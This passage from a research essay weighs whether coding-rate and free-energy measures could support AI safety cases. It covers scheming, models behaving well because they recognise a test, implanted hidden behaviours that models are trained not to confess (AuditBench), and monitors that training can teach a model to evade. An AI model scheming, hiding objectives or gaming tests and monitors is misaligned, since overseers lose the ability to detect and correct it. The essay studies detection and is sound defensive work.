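The effect is probably real, but its cause is uncertain. *Emergence of Segmentation* takes it as confirmation that the layers work as designed, although the attention step as derived can raise the coding rate it is meant to lower. A more direct explanation is that CRATE uses a single matrix for queries, keys and values, so each head scores tokens by their similarity, and patches of the same object tend to be similar. The coding rate led to this design, but a standard transformer could use it too.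 If a transformer with shared matrices and an ordinary second half in each layer produced the same outlines, the sharing would be enough to explain them. The DINO results show that a suitable training objective can also produce them.

Such a map is also limited as an explanation, because it can show that a network attended to a dog but not what the network inferred from the dog's appearance.

### Can another model predict what a neuron does?

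In *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, Bai and Ma (2024) tested interpretability in text models. They built CRATE models with 1 to 12 layers and compared them with GPT-2 models of the same depth and width, trained on the same text. A neuron here is one entry of the hidden vector in the second half of a layer. In CRATE, this vector is the sparse code, which has four times as many entries as there are features.

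Scoring a neuron starts with a record of how strongly it responded to each token in a set of text excerpts. One language model read some of these records and wrote a short explanation, such as "responds to words about sport". Another model received only the explanation and the text, and predicted the responses. The neuron's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. These scores are then averaged over the neurons in each layer, and over all layers except the last.

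Bai and Ma used three versions of the test. One OpenAI version mixes the excerpts that activate the neuron most with random ones, and the other uses only random excerpts. Anthropic's version uses much shorter excerpts, which favours neurons that rarely activate. The table shows correlations multiplied by 100, with CRATE first and GPT-2 second.

| Layers | Weights (millions) | Top and random | Random only | Short excerpts |
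|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 / 6.6 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 6.6 / 6.8 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 6.7 / 7.0 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 55.9 / 81.1 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 81.2 / 123.6 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

CRATE scored higher than GPT-2 at every depth except in the one-layer models, where GPT-2 was clearly ahead. The improvement of "up to 103%" in the paper's abstract comes from the six-layer models on the random-only test. In the largest models, CRATE's lead on the other two tests was only 7% and 3%. CRATE's scores also varied less from layer to layer than GPT-2's.

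All the scores are low. The 12-layer CRATE model's average correlation of 0.068 in the first test means that an explanation accounts for about half a percent of the variation in a neuron's responses. Some neurons may be well explained despite the low averages, but most neurons in both kinds of model remained hard to explain.

CRATE also predicted text less accurately than GPT-2. Bai and Ma suggest that forcing the codes to be sparse may cause this loss of accuracy. The largest version of CRATE tested has only 81 million weights.

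### Sparse autoencoders and the missing comparison

Researchers usually find interpretable units in a language model by training a sparse autoencoder on it after the model itself has been trained. The autoencoder is a small separate network that converts a layer's responses into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then reconstructs the responses from those features. This method works with existing models, and Bai and Ma cite work that applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. But the reconstruction is imperfect, and each layer needs its own autoencoder, which took Bai and Ma between four hours and a day to train on one processor.

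On short excerpts, adding a sparse autoencoder to GPT-2 raised its score by 38.1 points, while CRATE led plain GPT-2 by only about two points at three layers. On the OpenAI tests, which use longer excerpts, GPT-2 with an autoencoder scored below CRATE. Bai and Ma attribute this to the autoencoder's features being inactive almost 99% of the time. They also report that the autoencoder's advantage shrank in later layers.

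They then added autoencoders to CRATE. Its score rose 34.8 points on short excerpts but fell 10.2 on OpenAI's mixed test, where adding autoencoders to GPT-2 raised its score by 6.5. They conclude that CRATE's features were already better than GPT-2's, since autoencoders improved them less. But the 34.8-point gain also means that CRATE's built-in sparsity had achieved only a small part of what an autoencoder can on short excerpts.

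Bai and Ma ruled out two simple explanations for CRATE's lead over GPT-2. An earlier, less accurate copy of CRATE scored lower than the final one, so worse prediction did not by itself make neurons easier to explain. The number of weights did not explain the lead either, because the 12-layer CRATE scored higher on all three tests than the 6-layer GPT-2, and both have about 81 million weights.

Neither check separates the effect of the coding rate from that of sparsity. Bai and Ma credit the result to CRATE's built-in sparse coding, which comes from the sparsity term of sparse rate reduction and a standard algorithm that predates the theory. CRATE's ReLU and threshold routinely produce exact zeros, while GPT-2's activation function almost never does. The natural control is GPT-2 with a ReLU and a penalty on active neurons, tuned to the same sparsity as CRATE. If its neurons scored as well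 as CRATE's, sparsity would explain the result without the derivation from the coding rate.

### Recognising unusual inputs

A monitoring system might use the coding rate to flag inputs unlike anything in the training data. It would store the features of the training pictures in each class and measure how many extra bits a new picture adds. Let λᵢ be the mean square of a class's features along its i-th principal axis, and zᵢ the new picture's coordinate on that axis. For a large class, the added length is about 0.72 × D bits, plus an amount that is the same for every input, where

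D = Σ zᵢ²/(λᵢ + ε²/d).

D is large when the picture's features point in directions in which the class hardly varies. As ε shrinks, those directions account for most of D, and D becomes proportional to the squared distance from the class's subspace. An alarm based on coding length is therefore nearly equivalent to one based on subspace distance when ε is small. The MCR² classifier described earlier already computes such distances to choose a class, and an alarm would go off if even the closest class was too far away.

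D is also almost identical to the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far a point lies from a group of data. It differs in adding ε²/d to each variance, a common way to stabilise the calculation, and in measuring from the origin instead of the class average. Measuring from the origin is a disadvantage because opposite features get the same D. If every picture in a class has the features (1, 0) and ε² is 0.5, then D is 0.8 for another picture at (1, 0) and correctly higher, at 4, for one at (0, 1). But D is also 0.8 for a picture at (−1, 0), the opposite of everything in the class. Subtracting the class average first would correct this.

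MCR² could still help by producing features that suit such an alarm, provided the alarm compares a picture with each class separately. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each class occupied about 12 of the 128 dimensions, and all ten classes together occupied nearly 120. A random feature vector would have about 9% of its squared length in any one class's subspace, so it would be far from every class. But about 94% would lie in the space of all the classes together, so a coding length based on all the training features would barely detect it.

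Real unfamiliar pictures, however, do not produce random features. A network that has learned to recognise lorries may produce the same features for a tractor as for a lorry, and no score computed from those features could tell the two apart. An unfamiliar picture may also produce weak responses throughout the network, but rescaling every vector to length one removes this possible warning sign. ReduNet has a further problem because its layers divide every input among the known classes using weights that add up to one, which pulls even an unfamiliar picture towards the classes it most resembles.

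Two comparisons would show what the theory contributes. The first would apply D and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance to the same features, to test whether D is better at detecting unusual inputs. The second would apply the Mahalanobis distance to networks trained with MCR² and with cross-entropy, at equal accuracy, to test whether rate reduction produces features that make unusual inputs easier to detect.

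## What evidence would a safety claim based on these theories need?

A safety claim needs a reason to expect a model to behave in a certain way, and a number computed from its features or weights is only part of that reason. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power set out their reasons in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as an organised argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend.

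Developers have since begun to adopt the idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers of the most capable models to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes a rigorous argument harder. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, says the company now uses safety cases, requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and holds a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

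卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the September guidelines, describes how the review should work. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report on flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Each senior reviewer can veto the run, and auditors get enough access to check the argument. A developer who relied on a coding rate or a free energy would therefore have to defend every step of the argument linking that number to the model's behaviour.

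### Removing dangerous knowledge

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a language model no longer contains information on how to make a virus spread more easily. The developer could start with two sets of features, one for passages about this subject and one for harmless passages about biology, and use an editing method to lower the rate reduction ΔR between them to zero. The argument would then need four more steps.

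| From | To | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| ΔR is zero | No probe can tell the two sets apart | False in general, since opposite feature vectors can also give zero |
| No probe succeeds on the edited features | The weights no longer hold the knowledge | None |
| The weights no longer hold it | The model cannot work it out from what it still knows | None |
| The model cannot do the task now | It cannot do it after a little retraining | None |

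The concept-erasure experiments dealt with gender, race and other attributes that every example has. Knowledge of a procedure is different because it consists of many facts, most of them harmless on their own. A model that has lost one of these facts may infer it from the rest.

The claim therefore needs a direct test of ability. For example, the developer could retrain the edited model on related texts and count how many it takes for the ability to return. The developer could then run the same test on a model of the same size that was never trained on the dangerous texts. If the edited model needed 100 texts and the other needed 10,000, the edited model probably retained most of the knowledge. A coding rate would be useful if it predicted this difference without the retraining.

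### Behaving the same on unfamiliar inputs

A developer who has tested that a model refuses harmful requests in ordinary English may want to claim that it will also refuse them when they appear inside computer code. By definition, the distance D, described earlier as a possible alarm, shows whether a new input's features lie where familiar features lie.

The safety claim must next show that similar features lead to a similar answer. If every token had exactly the same features as in a familiar input, the later layers would compute the same answer. But the features are only close, and the coding rate does not limit how much the later layers can magnify a small difference.

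Even a consistent answer may be wrong. If a model consistently classifies a disguised request as ordinary code, D will be low and the model will comply. The correlation between sparse rate reduction and generalisation doesn't help here, because it was measured on new pictures from the same collection as the training pictures.

Free energy has a similar limitation, because it depends only on λ and the loss on the training examples. Two solutions with the same loss can behave differently on other inputs, and the developer may not want the one with the lower λ. In the cheese experiment by Elliott and colleagues, the agent first learned to head for the top-left corner and later learned to find the cheese. A tester who always put the cheese in that corner would see both versions succeed. The estimated λ differed between them, so the tester could use it to tell that something had changed, but not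 what the agent had learned.

Elliott and colleagues add that when an environment is easy to recognise, the best policy will recognise it and act accordingly, so a model may behave well in a test because it has identified the test. It therefore matters that OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set limits that block further progress. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not the later use of a model, when most unfamiliar inputs arrive.

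### Ruling out a hidden objective

Effective temperature provides the least evidence about hidden objectives. It measures how strongly the weights fluctuate during training. Two models trained at the same temperature with different rewards can learn different objectives, so we can't infer a model's objective from its temperature.

An argument from free energy would be more plausible. If a model acquires a new objective, its weights move to a different kind of solution, and the loss or λ should change. A developer who could explain every change in either might claim that no hidden objective had appeared. But an objective could also develop slowly, and there is no evidence that every new objective causes a visible change.

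A visible change would still need an explanation, since a jump in λ might mean that the model had acquired a goal or that it had learned to match brackets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a sudden change in test loss need not involve a sudden change in any single component. The timing of the drop does not help identify the components responsible.

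The theory suggests one way a wrong objective could arise. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use it to train the main model. Elliott and colleagues note that if a simpler pattern fits these choices about as well as the intended one, the formula predicts that the reward model's training will favour the simpler pattern. For example, the reward model might learn to prefer long answers instead of correct ones. Training the main model then amplifies the error. The reward model should learn the more complex, intended pattern only after enough comparisons. A developer could test this prediction by training reward models on different numbers of comparisons.

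### Knowing where to look

The theories could be useful well before they can support a claim of safety. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, argues in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that testing the finished model may not be enough. A scheming model can escape detection if it chooses well when to scheme and its developers don't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. Apollo Research is very uncertain, but considers it likely that scheming is much easier to detect in checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. A warning sign may be visible for a while and then disappear from view as training continues.

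Testing every checkpoint thoroughly would take a lot of resources. Suppose there are 100 checkpoints and the sign is visible in only four consecutive ones. Testing every twentieth checkpoint would take five tests and have a one in five chance of finding it. If a jump in λ indicated the right part of the run, five tests there would be enough. Apollo Research also proposes studying two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, and only the training data used between them. λ might help to choose the pair. λ would only have to pick better checkpoints than even spacing does to be worth using in this way.

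*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the training of large models as still "more alchemy than science" and argues that a mechanics of learning would give interpretability a rigorous foundation. It counts singular learning theory among the approaches that share this aim. Unlike a list of passed tests, a well-tested theory could apply to situations that nobody had tried.

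Outsiders are beginning to get some of the access that such work needs. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The company said it would offer checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment requires, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, one of the four, will analyse the insides of models during training. Apollo Research will examine, among other things, whether training rewards attempts to undermine safeguards, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

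In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi objects that the access falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff may see safety-case documents and at least one internal model, but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If a theory were tested on such a model under the same terms, the public would not learn whether it passed.

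### Five tests, in order

A measure should pass the following tests in this order, because a failure at one makes the later results hard to interpret.

1. Different teams must get the same value for the same standard transformer, at the size that developers now use. Sparse rate reduction fails this test, because it is not properly defined for ordinary attention. Teams can calculate the total rate R, but they have to agree on the layer, the precision, the feature length and whether to subtract the average. A model with 8,192 features also needs at least 8,192 feature vectors before the sample can fill every direction.

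2. The measure must forecast something before the result is known, such as the date of a change or the order in which several models will rank. The predicted switch from pentagon to hexagon was of this kind, but only for a Bayesian learner in a toy model. For networks trained by SGD, a theory of timing might resemble the Arrhenius law in chemistry, in which the rate of a reaction depends on exp(−barrier/T). If the barrier is 10, raising T from 1 to 2 makes a switch about 150 times as frequent. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tested a rule of this type in two small models. Some of the paper's experiments recovered known scaling laws, while others departed from the theory.

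3. It must do better than simpler methods. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system with classifiers that check a model's internal activity at every token it produces. Automated investigators then look into possible problems. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computation it monitors. An alarm based on the coding rate would have to catch something these classifiers miss, or cost less.

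4. Changing the measured quantity must change the behaviour. Researchers would raise or lower it while keeping the loss the same, and compare the effect with that of a random change of equal size. OpenAI's guidelines already call for experiments of this general kind. As 卜 reports, investigators of serious misbehaviour should look for its causes by removing or resampling parts of the process.

5. The measure must still work after someone has trained a model against it. A model trained to get a good score may keep the bad behaviour and lose only the warning sign. OpenAI therefore advises developers not to show automated graders a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Apollo Research warns that repeated repairs can have the same effect by accident. If developers add new training data whenever they see worrying reasoning, they may eventually teach the model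 to produce nicer reasoning.

The first test is hard to pass even for perplexity, a much simpler quantity. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of a model's cross-entropy in bits per token, so it is low when the model predicts text well. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI proposes to use perplexity and other tests to set limits on the abilities of future models. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

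Perplexity is hard to compare across models partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a word into two tokens and encodes each in 3 bits, while another treats the word as a single token and encodes it in 6 bits. Both give the word the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 8 per token and the second has 64. Coding rates involve more choices than perplexity does, so a safety standard would have to specify how to calculate them in more detail.

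### One input in a million

The coding rate is an average over many inputs, while a serious failure may depend on a very rare one. Suppose a hidden behaviour occurs on one input in a million, and that input has a feature vector of length one in a direction that no other input uses. The mean square along this direction is 0.000001. With 128 features and ε² = 0.5, the direction adds

½ log₂(1 + 128 × 0.000001/0.5) ≈ 0.0002 bits

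to the coding rate. If ordinary inputs spread evenly over the other 127 directions, the total rate is about 101 bits, so random differences between samples could easily hide the addition. A sample of 10,000 inputs would have only a 1% chance of containing the rare input at all. To have a 95% chance, researchers would need about three million.

Greater precision does not solve the problem. Lowering ε² to about 0.00004 would make the rare direction add a full bit, but each ordinary direction would then add about 6.5 bits more than before.

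An alarm that checks inputs one at a time avoids the averaging. D would be about 256 for the rare input, compared with about 11 for a typical input from a class that spreads evenly over 12 directions. The alarm would go off when the rare input arrived, but only because the example gives the behaviour its own direction. If the trigger were an unusual combination of familiar features, D might be unremarkable. A claim about rare behaviour therefore needs evidence from monitoring each input or finding the trigger, and a normal average rate adds almost no support.

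### When most alarms are false

Suppose a detector flags 95% of models with a hidden objective and 5% of models without one, and that 1% of all models have one. Among 1,000 models, the detector would flag, on average, 9.5 of the 10 with a hidden objective and 49.5 of the 990 without one. Only 9.5 of the 59 flags, or about 16%, would be correct.

Such a detector could still be useful, because an alarm raises the probability that a model has a hidden objective from 1% to 16%, which would justify a closer investigation. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to about 0.05%. However, these figures depend heavily on the share of models that have hidden objectives, which nobody knows. If half of them did, an alarm would be right 95% of the time, but a model that passed would still have a 5% chance of having a hidden objective.

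If 1% of models are faulty, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for nine out of ten alarms to be correct. To show this with 95% confidence, researchers would need to test about 3,000 sound models without a false alarm. They could also add a second detector. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, a model that set off both would have a 78% chance of being faulty. Two measures computed from the same features are unlikely to be independent, so pairing a coding rate with a test of behaviour would probably help more than pairing it with another coding rate.

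### An experiment with altered models

Testing a detector on models with known faults is the most practical way to measure its accuracy. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. They implanted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with invented documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

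A separate AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another model to write many different openings for the altered model to continue. Tools that read or changed internal features helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker method against confession, but made little difference on models trained on conversations.

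AuditBench can't provide a false-alarm rate, because all 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour. Fine-tuning can also leave traces of its own, and a detector might recognise those instead of the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and co-workers in which simple interpretability methods revealed what some models had learned from invented documents.

A new experiment could deal with both problems by adding two controls for each altered model, for 168 models in all:

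- A plain control trains on the same amount of ordinary text and learns no new habit.
- A harmless-secret control learns a trivial habit, such as preferring metric units, and trains in the same way not to admit it.

All three models would start from the same weights and use the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps. Their nominal temperatures would then be equal, so the models could not be told apart by their temperature settings. If a measure separated the altered models from the plain controls but not from the harmless-secret ones, it would be detecting hidden habits in general, and investigators would still have to find out which habits were dangerous.

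The researchers would use six of the 14 behaviours to choose the layers, the precision, the settings for estimating λ and the alarm threshold. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise set aside six behaviours to develop their tools. The other eight would provide 32 altered models and 64 controls for the test, and a separate team would hide which models were altered. The competing methods would include the loss on the same text, the total change in the weights, an activation classifier, and the AI agent with its best tool.

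The main result would be how many of the 32 altered models and how many of the 64 controls each method flagged. If a method flagged none of the controls, the researchers could be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate was below about 5%, assuming the controls were independent. The detector in the calculation above had about that rate, and most of its alarms were wrong.

The researchers could use the same models for the remaining tests. Halfway through fine-tuning, they would use each measure to predict how strongly the finished model would show its behaviour. AuditBench already provides 50 scenarios per behaviour for scoring this. They would then change the coding rate or λ in some altered models, make random changes of equal size in others, and see whether the behaviour weakened.

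Finally, they would train the altered models to match the controls' scores while keeping their behaviour, then run the detector again. This test is likely to be hard to pass. In AuditBench, tools that had worked on easier models often made the agent less successful on models trained more strongly not to confess.

Even a good detector may not help an investigator much. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate evidence that the investigating agent ignored, could not separate from noise or failed to turn into a correct guess. The experiment should therefore compare runs in which the agent receives the rate or λ with runs in which it receives a meaningless number in the same format.

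Success would justify trying the measure on a large reinforcement learning run, alongside existing monitors. It would not yet support a claim that such a run had produced no hidden objective. These altered models learned their behaviour from text during brief fine-tuning, and an objective that emerged from many thousands of rewarded tasks might affect the features and weights differently.
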